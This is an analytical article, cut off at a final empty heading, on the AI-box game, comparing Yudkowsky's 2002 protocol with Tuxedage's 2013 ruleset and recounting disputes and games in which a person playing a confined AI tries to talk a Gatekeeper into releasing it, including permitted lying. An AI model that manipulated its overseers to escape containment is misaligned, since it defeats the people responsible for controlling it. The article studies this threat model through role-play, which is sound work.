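# The Tuxedage AI-Box Experiment Ruleset: Its Provisions and Its Use by Later Players

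## The AI-box game and Yudkowsky's 2002 protocol

The AI-box game is a text conversation between two people. The AI party plays an artificial intelligence whose makers have confined it to a computer and let it communicate only by text. It tries to persuade the Gatekeeper party, who plays the person with the power to release it, to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, played the first two games in 2002 and afterwards wrote the Yudkowsky protocol, a set of rules for anyone who wanted to play further games. In September 2013, a player known as Tuxedage published an altered version, the Tuxedage AI-Box Experiment Ruleset, on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. His main change was to require the Gatekeeper party to read and answer what the AI party writes.

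### The dispute

The game came out of a recurring argument, which Yudkowsky (2002) wrote up as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. One person proposes to build an AI inside sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, and to keep it there until they are convinced it is safe. The other objects that this might hold a dull AI but not a transhuman one, meaning one well beyond human intelligence. Such an AI would make its keepers want to let it out, and better hardware would not help, because the weak point is the human. The first person doesn't see how this could happen, since they believe they can always say no, whatever the AI writes.

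That confidence rests on introspection. The person searches for a sentence that could change their mind, finds none, and concludes that none exists. Further argument does little to change that conclusion, and nobody in 2002 had a transhuman AI to test it with, so Yudkowsky played the AI himself. The doubter could resolve to believe anything, as firmly and as far in advance as they liked. The two would then talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if the doubter did not let him out.

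When a member of the list asked what such a game could prove, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that he wanted to show people they were wrong. They kept telling him that they could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI might say that would move them against their will. He wrote the same day that a clear demonstration that humans cannot keep the AI in would also make other containment proposals moot, such as building a bigger box, like a sealed laboratory, or training the AI in contact with the world and confining it afterwards.

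The experiment is much more informative when the human playing the AI succeeds than when they fail. If an ordinary human can persuade a resolute person in one evening, then "I can always just say no" is false of that person, and a far cleverer speaker should find it easier. Hal Finney, another member of the list, drew this inference at once. If the human fails, we learn very little about a transhuman AI, because the doubter has only held out against one human for a few hours.

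### The first games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean in July. Both men let him out. The handicap, his term for the sum the AI party pays if the AI is not released, was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky told Finney that McFadzean had held out for around four hours in total.

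Yudkowsky wrote the protocol after the second game, as a guide to possible future tests. In it he remarks that he had voluntarily kept to the AI party's restrictions in both games, and that he wished he had specified the Gatekeeper's restrictions earlier. This suggests that some of the Gatekeeper rules were written in response to things Russell or McFadzean tried, but the secrecy of the games makes that hard to confirm. By his own account, he later played three more games against people who offered him much larger stakes, winning the first and losing the next two. He says he stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

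### Time

The parties agree on a minimum time in advance, and the Gatekeeper party must talk to the AI for all of it. Yudkowsky says the Gatekeeper may not, for example, turn away from the screen and listen to classical music for two hours. He recommends that the AI party ask for at least two hours, since typing may be slower than people expect.

The minimum time binds only the Gatekeeper. After it has passed, play may continue for as long as the AI party can keep the Gatekeeper talking, which is how the McFadzean game reached four hours. Before then, the AI cannot lose unless the AI party concedes, so the Gatekeeper cannot announce at the start that any plea for freedom will trigger the destruction of the AI's hardware. The Gatekeeper also cannot stall by asking for a week to think, because the AI party may reply that a week has passed and resume the conversation.

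A similar rule covers demands that no human player could meet. If the Gatekeeper insists on a cure for cancer, the AI party types that it has provided one, and both players proceed as if the cure were real. Without this rule, the Gatekeeper party could win every game by asking for something only a real superintelligence could produce. Yudkowsky says the Gatekeeper must remain "engaged" with the AI, but he rules out only silence, turning away and impossible demands, and sets no standard for how long or thoughtful a reply must be.

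### What counts as release

The AI party wins only if the Gatekeeper really and voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Tricking the Gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to another question doesn't count.

Under the protocol, many actions that would let a real AI escape don't count as a win for the AI party. For example, the Gatekeeper might accept a complicated blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, or give the AI an internet connection that is supposed to be input-only but can still send requests to outside servers. A Gatekeeper party can therefore win after making a mistake that would have freed a real AI. Yudkowsky excludes these cases because the disputed claim was that an AI could take over a human mind through a text terminal, not that it could smuggle something past a careless guard.

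He simplifies the guard's position for the same reason. One Gatekeeper party plays one Gatekeeper, who has the sole power and the social right to decide whether to let the AI out. A real AI might persuade a night janitor with a cellphone, but the players may not explore that possibility unless they agree to it first. The Gatekeeper may ask the AI to rebut "advice" from imaginary friends but may not invent a committee for it to address, and the person playing the Gatekeeper may not consult real friends.

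### What each party may do

Yudkowsky's "primary rule" allows the AI party to use any means within these limits, including lying, without the ethical constraints that usually govern persuasion. The AI party may also play an honest AI, but the Gatekeeper party cannot know that it is doing so, and even a telephone call outside the game to vouch for the AI's honesty may be a tactic. If a real emergency requires the two people to trust each other, the AI party's remedy is to concede.

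The AI party also controls the facts of the fictional world. It supplies the result of every test the Gatekeeper runs on the AI or its products, so the Gatekeeper cannot report that the cancer cure killed the patients. If the Gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI party decides what they see, on the assumption that an AI this advanced could rewrite its code or disguise its thoughts. The AI party also writes the project's history, so the Gatekeeper cannot declare that the programmers built the AI to kill people. By default, the Gatekeeper character knows the AI project intimately and knows at least as much as the person playing them about the Singularity, the expected arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Players who want a more exotic scenario, such as one with the President as Gatekeeper or an AI decoded from an interstellar signal, should probably discuss it beforehand.

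The Gatekeeper never has to care what the AI party says, which balances the AI party's seemingly overwhelming advantage. The Gatekeeper can accept the whole backstory and every test result and still refuse to let the AI out, because no argument, however good, obliges them to give in. They may resist with logic or illogic, refuse to be convinced, or drop out of character, provided they keep talking until the minimum time is up.

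The Gatekeeper party also decides any dispute over the protocol, though the AI party may try to argue them into its own reading. This was part of Yudkowsky's answer to a complaint that the AI party might lie even in agreeing to the protocol. The Gatekeeper party has to send the message reporting a release, so the AI party cannot get away with cheating unless the Gatekeeper party consents, and he thought that obtaining such consent would itself show something. The safeguard works against a player who cheats alone, but it does not protect an onlooker from two players who agree to fake a result.

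### Money

The AI character can offer the Gatekeeper character anything within the game, but the person playing the AI can't offer the person playing the Gatekeeper real-world rewards, such as $100 after the game or payment through a third party, or hire thugs. Yudkowsky concedes that these are creative solutions, but they are not what he wants to test. The only real money at stake is the handicap, which the Gatekeeper party collects for holding out. A Gatekeeper party who gives in pays nothing. Yudkowsky mentions a harsher variant, an even bet in which the Gatekeeper party could also lose money, but wonders why the AI party would need a larger handicap.

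He suggests that the players publish their agreement and the size of the handicap on a public forum before they start. Afterwards the loser reports the result, which means the Gatekeeper party if the AI got out and the AI party if it did not. The Gatekeeper party signs the report with a digital signature if they have one. Announcing the game in advance makes it harder to play in private and report only the successes.

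### Secrecy

Neither party may ever reveal anything about the game except its outcome, unless both consent. Yudkowsky's reasons are that the players need not worry about embarrassment over the AI party's trickery or the Gatekeeper's obstinacy, and that if the AI gets out, doubters cannot read the full text log and decide that the argument would never have worked on them. When a member of the list asked to see the conversations in July 2002, Yudkowsky refused for the second reason and added that he didn't want "anyone else to know the human root password".

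The second reason has some merit. An argument built for one person's weaknesses may well look feeble to everyone else, and readers would learn little from it about how a different argument could affect them. But secrecy is a serious drawback for outsiders, who have only the result and the two players' word, and cannot tell whether the Gatekeeper gave way to something an AI might really say or to some private consideration about the game.

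Two days after the announcement, Finney pointed out a related gap. The Gatekeepers had said they were firmly committed, but they had not explained why they wanted to keep the AI in or what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed a public conversation before each game, in which third parties could question the Gatekeeper and supply reasons for holding firm. Readers could then judge the Gatekeeper's commitment without seeing the game. Yudkowsky promised to suggest this the next time he set up a game, and he added it to the protocol page as a recommendation, not a rule.

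### Neither a fair game nor a proof

Yudkowsky states in the protocol that the parties are "not attempting to play a fair game" but trying to resolve a disputed question. If one side has no chance of winning, that is a legitimate answer. When Anders Sandberg proposed running the scenario with his gaming group, Yudkowsky was interested but asked him to label the results as roleplaying. Roleplayers want both sides to have a fair chance, and Yudkowsky suspected they would also want to let the AI escape by planting a Trojan horse, a gift with a hidden use, which his protocol does not count as a win.

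The choice of Gatekeeper mattered for the same reason. When Yudkowsky wrote the protocol, his policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing as a way to contain transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine being persuaded. A win against someone who was merely curious would not have tested the claim in dispute.

Yudkowsky wrote that although he sometimes called the game an experiment, its results are "strictly anecdotal evidence". He left readers to decide, based on their own philosophy of science, whether that is better than no evidence. He also listed more elaborate versions that others might try, such as using a committee of Gatekeepers or having a third-party judge decide whether a Trojan horse had worked, but said he did not have time to run them himself.

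### Tuxedage's first two games

Tuxedage first played the game in January 2013, as the AI against a Gatekeeper called Leotal, also known as MixedNuts. He lost, and one of his later opponents said the game lasted six hours. The Gatekeeper wrote afterwards that he had wrongly treated it as a battle of wits for bragging rights. He already knew of the vulnerability that Tuxedage targeted but had not expected it to matter. Though he won, he found the experience emotionally wrecking.

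In his September 2013 report, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage recalled that he had sworn never to play again because losing had put him in "incredibly frustrating weird mental states". But losing had also convinced him that an AI could get out far more easily than most people assume.

In his next game, Tuxedage switched sides and played the Gatekeeper, this time against Fjoelsvider, a regular in the LessWrong chat channel. Fjoelsvider believed that an AI could escape easily and wanted to test this by playing one. They used Yudkowsky's rules, and Tuxedage did not prepare. About halfway through, he began to wonder whether he could do more than wait for time to run out, and he set out to persuade the AI to stay in its box. Fjoelsvider conceded after 1 hour and 20 minutes of a possible two hours. The exchange came to 7,066 words.

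As Tuxedage pointed out, the protocol permits this, since the AI can lose before the minimum time is up only by conceding. The result is still odd by the standard of 2002, because Yudkowsky had wanted Gatekeepers who could not imagine being persuaded, and both players here already thought that an AI could talk its way out. After playing each part once, Tuxedage found the rules lacking and wrote his own.

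## What the Tuxedage ruleset changed

Tuxedage published the full text of his ruleset on his blog on September 4, 2013. It alters Yudkowsky's protocol but keeps much of the original wording. In his LessWrong post, Tuxedage explained only the changes to how the Gatekeeper party must behave during play. Information about the other changes comes from players who later quoted or described particular clauses, and their accounts differ in places.

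### The duty to engage

Tuxedage complained that Yudkowsky's rules let the Gatekeeper party type "k" after every message without reading or considering any of them, which he thought was against the spirit of the experiment. The rules also let the Gatekeeper party browse Facebook or chat with other people during the game, which he thought broke immersion. He banned both with a duty to engage, which requires the Gatekeeper party to read, consider and answer what the AI party writes, and do nothing else in the meantime.

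The complaint is only partly fair. Yudkowsky had already required the Gatekeeper to "actually talk to the AI" and to "remain engaged", and someone who types "k" for two hours without reading is hardly engaged. But his sentence about engagement forbids only one specific way of disengaging, which is making demands that nobody could simulate. Another clause lets the Gatekeeper party resist by any means as long as they keep talking, and typing "k" arguably counts as talking. The Gatekeeper party also decided how to interpret the protocol, so an AI party who objected to these replies could only try to persuade them.

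The complaint about multitasking is weaker, because Yudkowsky had already ruled out turning away from the terminal and had said that the Gatekeeper party may not talk to friends. But a person who keeps a second window open while replying has not turned away. Tuxedage may have had his own conduct in mind. Halfway through his game as Gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, he wondered in a chat message whether he could convince the AI to stay in the box, and someone whose name he removed told him to do it. He seems to have been talking to a third person during play, which the old rule about friends arguably forbade.

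Other players also disagreed about what the old rules allowed. One thought a Gatekeeper could look away from the monitor and do nothing for two hours. Another thought the Gatekeeper had to read the text but could answer every message with the same obscenity. So a clearer rule was useful, even if Yudkowsky had meant much the same thing.

### How much engagement is enough

The duty doesn't require good answers. In the post that announced it, Tuxedage advised Gatekeepers to ask their own questions, to remember that illogic was on their side, and to give "half-hearted replies" to anything hard to answer. Double, a LessWrong user who later played the AI under the ruleset, interpreted the duty similarly in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, writing that the Gatekeeper must read everything and make "some sort of meaningful response", but need not do any particular thing the AI party asks.

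This leaves little difference between a permitted half-hearted reply and a forbidden "k". The AI party also sees only the replies and can't tell whether the Gatekeeper party has read a message carefully or has Facebook open beside it, so in practice the duty depends on the Gatekeeper party's honesty.

It is also unclear how quickly the Gatekeeper must answer. One of Tuxedage's readers took the rule to mean that the Gatekeeper may not deliberately ignore the AI, but may take as long as they need to understand a difficult argument. A Gatekeeper who insisted on this interpretation could have slowed Tuxedage down a great deal, and his approach relied on speed. He justified the rule as making the Gatekeeper consider the AI's arguments, but he also said that the requirement to respond helped him keep his opponent from considering each argument carefully.

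Tuxedage reminded people playing the AI that the Gatekeeper has to reply to them, "but not vice versa". When Double advertised for an opponent in *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested*, a commenter called this a flaw, because the AI party could reply at random intervals and leave the Gatekeeper staring at a blank screen for half an hour. Yudkowsky's minimum time also bound only the Gatekeeper, but a long silence is harder on the Gatekeeper under Tuxedage's rules, which forbid doing anything else while waiting.

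### The 2013 argument over the duty

Some readers objected to the duty when Tuxedage announced it. One argued that Yudkowsky's version was truer to the spirit of the experiment, since any real gatekeeping procedure would try to make things harder for the AI. Another replied that paying attention to the AI was in that spirit too, and asked why anyone would build an AI in a box only to ignore it.

The reply is partly right. People would build a boxed AI to get something from it, so somebody would have to read its output. But that person wouldn't necessarily have to discuss the AI's release. A guard could study its work on cancer and ignore its pleas for freedom, but the duty to engage doesn't allow that.

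A third reader accepted that the Gatekeeper should read what the AI types, but thought it was too much to demand clever responses or even full sentences. This reader would have allowed the Gatekeeper to answer "I don't want to talk about it" or to stay silent. Yudkowsky's protocol was less strict about reading, but it did not let the Gatekeeper stop talking before the minimum time was up.

One commenter saw how requiring players to read and consider every statement would add realism, since there is little point in keeping an AI only to type "lol" at it. But they feared the requirement would cause more "rules lawyering" than it was worth, given the sort of people likely to play. The fear seems reasonable, since nobody can check from the log whether a person has considered something.

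Tuxedage wrote that he had designed his rules to be "marginally more advantageous to the AI" by removing the worst techniques available to a Gatekeeper. He believed he could also have beaten SoundLogic, his first opponent under the new rules, under the old ones. Against other people, he thought his chances would have been only very slightly lower under the old rules. Another commenter, apparently SoundLogic, described the changes as patches for a few holes and doubted that they had made a difference, since he would have been too curious to ignore the AI. A reader added that people without curiosity seem unlikely to play the game, much less pay to play it.

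These are guesses from the two people who had just played, but the point about curiosity is plausible, because few people will pay for a conversation and then refuse to read it. The point applies less well to a Gatekeeper who mainly wants to win.

In a 2014 LessWrong discussion, one participant defended the Gatekeeper's many advantages on the grounds that an AI win despite them makes the AI's case stronger. By the same reasoning, the duty makes an AI win a little less impressive, because it removes one of those advantages. It also makes Gatekeeper wins more informative, since a Gatekeeper who wins by not reading hasn't shown whether the AI's arguments can be resisted.

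### Leaving early

Yudkowsky forbade the Gatekeeper party to stop talking before the minimum time was up, but named no penalty. If someone walked out, the players could treat the game as void. Players report that under the Tuxedage ruleset the AI party wins instead.

A commenter on Double's advertisement understood this rule to cover any form of disengagement, while another LessWrong user described it as applying only if the Gatekeeper leaves early. Under the broader reading, an AI party might claim victory because the Gatekeeper glanced at their email. It is unclear which reading is closer to what Tuxedage wrote, but nobody seems to have claimed a win over a brief lapse of attention.

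One player suggested that the rule was meant for games with money at stake. Without a penalty for leaving, a Gatekeeper could leave in the first minute to protect their stake or to secure a donation to a favorite charity. Some penalty does seem necessary in that case, but counting the departure as a release is much more than is needed to stop this abuse. A real guard who walks away has kept the AI in the box. The commenter on Double's advertisement made a similar point, saying that people should shut down a real AI that behaved revoltingly and that humanity would lose nothing by doing so, but that in the game it would mean defeat.

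Players proposed two alternatives. One was to treat an early departure as a draw, since the AI has not escaped but there is little point in building an AI that nobody talks to. The other was to give the Gatekeeper a shutdown option that would cost both players money, but cost the Gatekeeper less than releasing the AI. Either would have reduced the AI party's incentive to make the Gatekeeper quit, which some later players tried to do.

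### The time limit

Yudkowsky's protocol lets the players choose the minimum time and recommends at least two hours. Tuxedage's standard time appears to have been two and a half hours. In *I played the AI Box Experiment again! (and lost both games)*, published later in September 2013, Tuxedage says that one game lasted exactly two and a half hours and that his opponent had to leave immediately after the allotted time. Double also refers to a timer of two and a half hours.

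The confusion comes partly from Tuxedage. In the same report, he resolves to make sure that future Gatekeepers have at least four hours free, even if the experiment "would last for two". He wanted the extra time because he had kept the rule that play may continue after the minimum time. The player who described the rule on leaving early also gave the limit as two hours. Both were probably rounding down or thinking of the older recommendation.

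### Inducements and stakes

Yudkowsky's rule against offering real-world inducements mentioned only the AI party. The Tuxedage version begins "Neither party may offer any real-world considerations", so it also applies to the Gatekeeper party. The change probably makes little practical difference, because the 2002 protocol already said that no real-world material stakes should be involved except for the handicap. That would rule out a Gatekeeper party paying the AI party to concede.

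The examples in the clause are still about the AI party, who may not promise $100 after the game or have someone else pay it. The passage as players quoted it in 2014 lacks Yudkowsky's sentence about hiring thugs, but it includes the general ban on material stakes, which would presumably cover hiring thugs.

Tuxedage then added that the Gatekeeper party may not withdraw the stakes once the game has begun. This rule would have had little use in 2002, when only the AI party stood to pay anything. The quoted clause still defines the handicap as a payment from the AI party to the Gatekeeper party if the AI stays in the box. But Tuxedage's opponents paid him to play and owed him more if he got out, so the Gatekeeper was now the one with a reason to back out.

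The direction of payment also helps explain a clause that puzzled the commenter on Double's advertisement. The clause lets the AI party reduce the wager after the game at its own discretion. The commenter guessed that this meant the AI party could accept less than it had won, and wondered why the rule did not mention both parties. The guess makes sense for games like Tuxedage's, where a winning AI party might want to forgive part of the debt. But if the AI party owes the handicap, a literal reading would let it lose the game and then reduce what it owes, which Tuxedage can hardly have intended.

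An AI party could easily use this power as a bribe by offering, during play, to reduce the wager in return for release. That would be a real-world inducement, so the first clause should forbid it. Double avoided all these questions by dropping the money, on the grounds that people want to play well without it.

### No taking back a release

Another new clause makes a release final. Once the Gatekeeper has let the AI out, they may not retract the decision, argue that it does not count, or call the method of persuasion invalid. This protects the AI party from a Gatekeeper who gives in and then tries to back out because of the money at stake.

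The new clause also reduces the authority of the Gatekeeper party, who had the final say in disputes under Yudkowsky's protocol. A Gatekeeper who gave in to a real bribe would seem to have no way to object afterwards. The sensible reading is that the clause covers only persuasion within the rules, but "Regardless of the methods of persuasion" is very broad. It is unclear whether the Gatekeeper party kept the final say in other disputes.

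If the AI party tricked a Gatekeeper into typing "You are out," the Gatekeeper might still argue that they never decided to let the AI out, so they had no release to retract.

### The 2014 dispute over real information

The clause on final release ends with an awkward sentence that people argued about on LessWrong in 2014. The argument began with a question about *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel by Yudkowsky that was then unfinished. Someone asked whether Yudkowsky, if he played the AI, could offer to tell the Gatekeeper how the story ended. The AI character might know the ending, but the information would also be true outside the game, and the person playing the Gatekeeper might want it more than they wanted to win.

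One answer was to treat the ending like the cure for cancer. The AI party types that it has provided the ending, and both players proceed as if it had, but the AI party doesn't reveal a real ending. Another participant thought that offering a real ending broke the rules, because it was like bribing the person playing the Gatekeeper with cryptocurrency.

Some of the discussion was about whether the AI could know the ending. Defenders of the idea suggested that a superhuman AI could work it out from the existing chapters and an understanding of human psychology, or could at least write an ending that felt right. A skeptic replied that "superhuman" does not mean able to know anything, and that an AI with access to everybody's inner life would already be out of its box. This debate doesn't settle the question about the rules, because even if the AI character could know the ending, the person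 receiving it would still be getting something real.

The questioner then turned the offer into a threat. An AI party might start spoiling books and television shows. The Gatekeeper character, who is guarding the world against a dangerous AI, would ignore this, but the person playing the Gatekeeper might mind enough to forfeit.

The participant who had objected to the offer thought the ruleset also excluded spoilers, and pointed to its statement that the AI is "permitted to say anything with no real world repercussions". On this reading, the AI party may say only things that have no effect outside the game, and spoilers are excluded because they do have one.

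Someone else read the sentence differently, to mean that the AI may say anything and that what it says has no real-world repercussions, so promises and threats made during the game do not bind anyone afterwards. The sentence continues "for any statement parties have said", which supports this second reading. The phrase makes sense if the repercussions are consequences that players might face for their words, but very little sense as a limit on what the AI may say.

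The first participant accepted the correction and announced that in their own games the AI must also not say anything with real-world repercussions. This rule would exclude the spoilers, but taken literally it would exclude much else, because the AI party is trying to change a real person's mind and may upset them. A narrower rule against revealing true information that the other player cares about would have been enough.

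Without an extra rule, whether the AI party may use spoilers depends on how they use them. The ban on offering real-world considerations covers an offer to reveal the ending. A threat to reveal it is less clearly an offer, and an AI party who simply types out a spoiler has offered nothing. Yudkowsky's protocol has the same gap, although he would probably have said, as he did of bribes and thugs, that this was not what he wanted to test.

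### What stayed the same

Tuxedage's rules still let the Gatekeeper party drop out of character. Players quoted Yudkowsky's clause on this in the 2014 discussion, and one said the clause was the main reason they could not understand how the AI ever won. Tuxedage recommended the tactic to Gatekeepers and said he had not yet seen a ruleset that disallowed it. A Gatekeeper under his rules can therefore say that this is only a game and that they intend to win it, as long as they keep reading and answering.

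The AI party also kept its control over the facts of the fictional world, including the power to supply a cure or skip ahead in time. This control continued to worry people. The commenter on Double's advertisement feared that the AI party could force its release by announcing that five billion years had passed and that the Gatekeeper now understood how minds work. But under Yudkowsky's wording, the Gatekeeper can accept that the time has passed and still refuse. Alexei, one of Tuxedage's later opponents, had a similar concern, and Tuxedage agreed to let him control the facts instead.

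Another reader of the advertisement pointed to a problem that Tuxedage had not fixed. The AI party establishes the facts of the setting, and the AI character may lie, but the rules provide no way to tell which of the two is speaking. If the AI party types that the AI's makers tested it thoroughly, the Gatekeeper cannot know whether this is a fact of the setting or only the AI's claim.

The Tuxedage ruleset also preserved secrecy. When a reader asked SoundLogic whether he still endorsed his decision to release the AI, he replied that he could not say much more without violating the rules. Another reader offered $20 to see the log, and Tuxedage declined. The other player, apparently SoundLogic, would consider $1,000 and a promise of secrecy, but said the buyer would still have to talk to Tuxedage. This fits Yudkowsky's requirement that both parties consent to any disclosure.

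Tuxedage shared Yudkowsky's worry about how doubters would read a log. He also confirmed other reasons for secrecy that a reader had suggested, including that a log might expose the Gatekeeper's personal weaknesses and portray both players in ways that could harm them. He did let one outsider, Leotal, read the SoundLogic log and confirm the result. Leotal was the Gatekeeper who had beaten him in January, and Tuxedage called him a "sorta independent authority".

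## Tuxedage's own games under the ruleset

In September 2013, Tuxedage reported three games he had played as the AI under his own rules. He won the first, against SoundLogic, and lost the next two.

### SoundLogic

SoundLogic was a good opponent for a first test because he had won all his previous games as Gatekeeper and, according to Tuxedage, was a stranger who truly wanted to win. He paid $20 to play and owed another $40 if he let the AI out. He wanted to play because he could not imagine what kind of argument might persuade him. Yudkowsky had looked for Gatekeepers who said much the same, but SoundLogic saw this as a gap in his knowledge rather than a reason to feel safe. He gave Tuxedage a 1% chance of winning, then raised it to 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games.

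Tuxedage spent a few hours preparing. He gathered information about SoundLogic's views and personality, much of it second-hand, and scripted 30 to 40 possible approaches, expecting to have time for seven or eight at most. About halfway through the game, he abandoned an approach that was working and improvised another. SoundLogic told him afterwards that he had been close to giving in at that point, and he did give in later, before Tuxedage reached the tactics he was saving for last.

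Before the game, SoundLogic gave a real "oracle" AI, one built only to answer questions, a 30% chance of beating him. Afterwards he raised that to 99% or higher. He also gave Tuxedage a 90% chance of beating the average person, which is a high estimate to base on one game.

SoundLogic wanted to wait a week before deciding whether he stood by the release. After "a fair bit of thought", he said that he did not. But he did not consider it a spur-of-the-moment lapse, because the state of mind had lasted quite a while. Under the ruleset, a release is final, so his change of mind did not affect the result. It shouldn't affect what we learn from the game either, since a real AI would need to keep its guard persuaded only until it got out.

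### How much the duty to engage helped

Tuxedage compared his fast-paced approach to speed chess and said that a rule he had added, which requires Gatekeepers to respond, helped him. However, he estimated that the ruleset was only marginally better for the AI.

Both statements can be true if most Gatekeepers, like the curious SoundLogic, would have answered Tuxedage without the rule. It guaranteed the replies his approach needed, but he would probably have received them anyway.

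The comparison with Tuxedage's January loss to Leotal doesn't settle the matter. He said that most of his tactics against SoundLogic were refined versions of those he had used against Leotal, before the new ruleset existed. But Leotal had kept talking for six hours, so silence didn't cause that loss. By September Tuxedage also had a different opponent and a better script, and the effects of these changes can't be separated.

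Tuxedage's estimate of "marginally" is plausible as an average over the sort of people who volunteered to play him, but it is harder to defend for a Gatekeeper willing to type "k" for two hours. A fast series of arguments would achieve nothing against such a person, and a rule that forced real replies could decide the game.

### The fees

Tuxedage disliked playing the AI, so after beating SoundLogic he set fees he hoped would put people off: $150 to play and another $150 if he won. Readers offered him so much money that he raised the fees to $300 and $450. He then accepted the two highest bidders, partly to find out whether he had beaten SoundLogic through skill or luck.

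Tuxedage gives the stakes in both of these games as $300 to play and $750 if he won. The $750 probably includes the $300, so a win would have added $450.

Having the Gatekeeper party pay, the reverse of Yudkowsky's handicap, changed the AI party's position much more than the Gatekeeper's. Under either arrangement, a Gatekeeper who holds out ends up with more money than one who gives in, by $20 in Yudkowsky's game against McFadzean and apparently by $450 here. Yudkowsky lost money when he failed, so his handicap showed some confidence that he would win, whereas Tuxedage's fee showed no such confidence because he earned $300 even if he lost.

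SoundLogic's payments went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded, and Alexei's were to go there too if he lost. Tuxedage argued that donating the money ruled out a secret refund to SoundLogic. This is a reasonable precaution against collusion, but it also gives a Gatekeeper who would have donated to MIRI anyway less reason to hold out.

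### The amendment for Alexei

Alexei had responded to the SoundLogic report with a public challenge, calling the AI's victories "weak sauce" and saying it was not that hard to say no. Tuxedage was reluctant because they already knew each other a little, but the stakes and the prospect of an interesting opponent changed his mind. Alexei put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2%, while Tuxedage put it at 90%.

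They arranged the game a week and a half ahead, and once Alexei had money at stake he thought harder about how he might lose. He worried that the rules gave the AI an easy way to win. For example, the AI might announce that it had a mathematical algorithm that compelled the Gatekeeper to release it, and the Gatekeeper would have to obey. He also worried that the AI party, which controlled the backstory, could establish that the makers had taken impossibly great care over safety, and that he might then feel compelled to let the AI out.

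The first worry seems mistaken, at least under Yudkowsky's wording, which always lets the Gatekeeper refuse. The second is better founded. If the other player can simply declare the AI safe, a Gatekeeper who plays sincerely and would release a safe AI can refuse only by ignoring their own judgment.

The two players first tried to solve this by changing the scenario. One idea was that the Gatekeeper had found the AI's computer in a desert, so that no competent organization was behind it. The additions grew into what Tuxedage called a "monstrous web of rules", and he eventually agreed to a simpler change that let the Gatekeeper, not the AI, decide the facts of the fictional world. The players otherwise kept to the Tuxedage ruleset.

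This gave Alexei a lot of power. He could declare that the makers had ignored safety and that the AI was therefore almost certainly unfriendly, which is the kind of backstory Yudkowsky had forbidden the Gatekeeper to invent. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died each day he kept it confined, he could reply that in this world nobody died. A narrower amendment could have stopped the AI party from declaring itself safe without letting the Gatekeeper dismiss any argument that depended on a fact.

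Alexei won after exactly two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. He said he had come close to losing a couple of times, and according to Tuxedage he became convinced that he would have lost under the original rules. Tuxedage thought in hindsight that accepting the amendment was a mistake, but he had expected it to reduce his chances only marginally and refused to use it as an excuse. He thought his greatest mistake was misreading Alexei's personality, which he had expected to understand because they had met before.

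Neither view can be checked. Alexei's deserves some weight because he knew which arguments had nearly worked on him, though he was also praising an opponent he had just beaten. Either way, the game is weak evidence of how hard it is to win as the AI under the ordinary ruleset, because the players had removed one of the AI party's main powers.

### The anonymous Gatekeeper

The other bidder, who remained anonymous for personal reasons, played as Gatekeeper under the Tuxedage ruleset, apparently without amendments. The Gatekeeper put Tuxedage's chances of winning below 1%, while Tuxedage put them at 85%. Tuxedage lost again, in a game that took five hours and ran to about 17,000 words.

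The Gatekeeper expected that anyone who did not take the AI's words very seriously would win easily. They planned to steer the conversation towards subjects that would not matter to them, and this worked to some extent for a long time. The tactic also seems to have been within the rules, since a Gatekeeper can fulfil the duty to engage without caring about the subject.

Tuxedage eventually found a way to make the Gatekeeper care. The Gatekeeper called it a "very major and creative exploit", but said it broke no rules and was nothing like a real-life threat. They recognized what was happening just in time, and thought they might well have given in if Tuxedage had not written so much about his earlier games.

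Those reports had also helped the Gatekeeper prepare. Knowing that Tuxedage relied on scripts, the Gatekeeper set out to deceive him, and Tuxedage spent much of the game using the wrong approaches. He had assumed that the AI party would do all the preparation and that Gatekeepers would care more about learning something than about winning. The rules supported neither assumption. The duty to engage requires the Gatekeeper to respond, but not honestly, and a false response may be worse for a scripted AI party than none because it leads them to the wrong part of the script.

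Judging by the lengths of the two lost games, Alexei and Tuxedage together typed about 87 words a minute, and the anonymous Gatekeeper and Tuxedage about 57. The slower pace is consistent with Tuxedage's statement that the deception had disrupted his rhythm, but both players may simply have been tired after typing for five hours.

### Overtime

Alexei had to leave as soon as the allotted time was up. Tuxedage still had tactics prepared and suspected he would have won if they had continued, but under the rules a Gatekeeper can leave once the time is up.

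Tuxedage got extra time against the anonymous Gatekeeper. Near the end, he realized he was being tricked, made statements that he thought the Gatekeeper couldn't walk away from, and then tried to recover. If they had agreed to the usual two and a half hours, about half of the game was overtime. He still lost. By his account, the deception had already broken the Gatekeeper's immersion, and his later attempts were weaker because they depended on the earlier ones.

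More time would have given Tuxedage more chances in the Alexei game, but he had at least as much reason to expect overtime to help in the anonymous game, and he lost that too. This makes his explanation of the Alexei game less convincing.

### Former opponents as witnesses

Tuxedage expected people to doubt a result with an unnamed player, so Alexei read the log of the anonymous game, as Leotal had read the SoundLogic log. Both confirmed that the players had followed the rules and the spirit of the experiment, and Alexei added that the anonymous game was real.

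A reader of the log can see whether the Gatekeeper agreed to release the AI, whether that agreement looked like a real decision or a trick, whether the AI party offered a bribe in the chat, and whether the Gatekeeper gave proper replies. The log's readers had played against Tuxedage, so they knew the rules well and were hard to shock with his methods.

A log does not show what happened outside it, such as whether the Gatekeeper had Facebook open or the players had made a private deal beforehand. Two people could also write a convincing log together. Alexei's assurance that the anonymous game was real is worth more if he knew who the Gatekeeper was or had evidence beyond the text, but he mentions neither in his statement.

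Tuxedage chose both readers, and both had ties to him. They had beaten him, so they had no obvious need to exaggerate his ability, though Alexei had already said how much his own game against Tuxedage impressed him. Their word makes a crude fabrication less likely, which matters most for the SoundLogic game because Tuxedage had more to gain from inventing a win than a loss.

### Skill, luck and the final record

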